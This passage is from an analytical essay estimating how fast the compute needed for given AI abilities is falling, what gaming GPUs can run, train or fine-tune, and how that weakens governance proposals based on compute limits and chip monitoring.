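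Even the shortest estimate for a gaming card, 1.4 years, is longer than the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI measured. One reason may be that the first model to reach a score is much larger than it needs to be, so later ones can catch up quickly. Some of the older frontier models may also have had far fewer than a trillion parameters. And tests overstate what small models can do, as the difference between their scores on public and private questions suggests.

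### What the halving model leaves out

The model size needed for some abilities shrinks faster than for others. If Li is right about obscure facts, a phone would never match a trillion-parameter model's memory of them. Nobody has measured how long the required size takes to halve for long agent tasks.

The formula also leaves out speed. At 14 tokens a second, a task that takes 100,000 tokens would run for about two hours. Qwen3.5 9B passed o1's score on GPQA Diamond less than two years after o1 came out, but it generates so many reasoning tokens that it is of little use for quick answers on a phone.

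Past progress also had causes that may not last. Epoch AI gives three main reasons for the short lag on gaming cards: developers of open-weight models increased their training compute about as fast as developers of closed models, small models were distilled from large ones, and graphics cards got better. The lag would grow if companies stopped releasing their weights or found ways to stop others from distilling their models. The memory shortage is already slowing hardware improvements.

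### Training at home

Training a model from scratch takes far more computation than running one. An RTX 4090 can do about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or about 2,200 years of work for that card.

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year, then in about seven years one card could reproduce Kimi K2.5's abilities with a year of training. The wait would be 3.3 years at 10-fold a year and a little under two years at 60-fold. These estimates are optimistic, because no card works at full speed for a whole year. The faster rates also include gains from distillation and from text generated by larger models, so someone training at home would still depend on earlier work in data centres.

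Memory is a further obstacle. Training with AdamW requires storing each parameter, its gradient and two running averages. At 32 bits each, these four numbers take 16 bytes per parameter, so a 24-gigabyte card could hold only about 1.5 billion parameters, before counting the memory needed for the text it is processing.

Byrnes's claim that one gaming GPU could train a human-level AI depends on a learning method nobody has found, so these trends neither support nor refute it.

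Changing an existing model is much easier. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on another 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or less than two hours on an RTX 4090 at full speed. The training fits in the card's memory if the owner compresses the model and trains only a small set of added parameters. So a home user can already adapt a strong model to new purposes, including ones that its developer tried to prevent.

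### Rules that depend on large computers

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on the fact that training takes huge data centres, which governments can find and inspect. The plan in *The Closing Window* would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

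Better algorithms weaken this plan in two ways. Developers can train more capable models without exceeding the limit, so governments have to keep lowering it. And as the limit falls, smaller groups of chips can exceed it, so inspectors have to find and monitor those too. If a single gaming card could train a dangerous model, controlling compute would probably no longer work. *The Closing Window* classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method.

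Forethought notes that one proposed international agreement sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. An RTX 4090 would take about 380 years to do that much computation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year, then after 5.4 years the same card could reach that ability with one year of computation. If it falls 60-fold a year, the card could do so after a year and a half.

Epoch AI projects that a fixed limit on training compute, like the one in the European Union's AI Act, will cover more and more models as developers use more compute. Regulators then have to deal with a large number of models or raise the limit, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

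Developers could also try to avoid inspection by spreading a training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They suggest limiting how fast data can enter and leave each group of chips (128, for example). The chips could still run a model that answers questions, because text takes up little data. But it would be hard to use them in a larger training run, which usually has to exchange updates for billions of parameters. These limits wouldn't stop someone from running a model at home.

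For this reason, *The Closing Window* focuses mainly on preventing dangerous training. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train may run on only a few. The weights of the top open models total about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary external drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from the lag on gaming cards that new frontier abilities will probably be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". If so, a government that discovers a dangerous ability in a new model has about a year to act before people can run something similar at home. It might have longer for abilities that depend on long tasks, where small models are further behind.

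Forethought argues that a limit on training compute could stay effective for longer than these calculations suggest, because gains that depend on scale would slow once training runs stopped growing. It estimates that, with training compute fixed, the compute needed for a given ability would halve every 13 months. At that rate, a gaming card would take about nine years to catch up with the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, instead of 5.4, and governments would have less reason to restrict research.

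But gains from better data may not slow as much, and developers could still use existing strong models to teach smaller ones without breaking a limit on compute. Such a limit would therefore do more to prevent new abilities than to keep existing ones off personal devices.

Forethought also points out that scale dependence makes the opposite policy less effective, where governments slow down research on algorithms but let training runs keep growing, as some plans propose. At a large enough scale, even a badly built version of a better method clearly beats the old one, as a poor Transformer would beat an LSTM today, so it would be hard to keep researchers from finding the better method.
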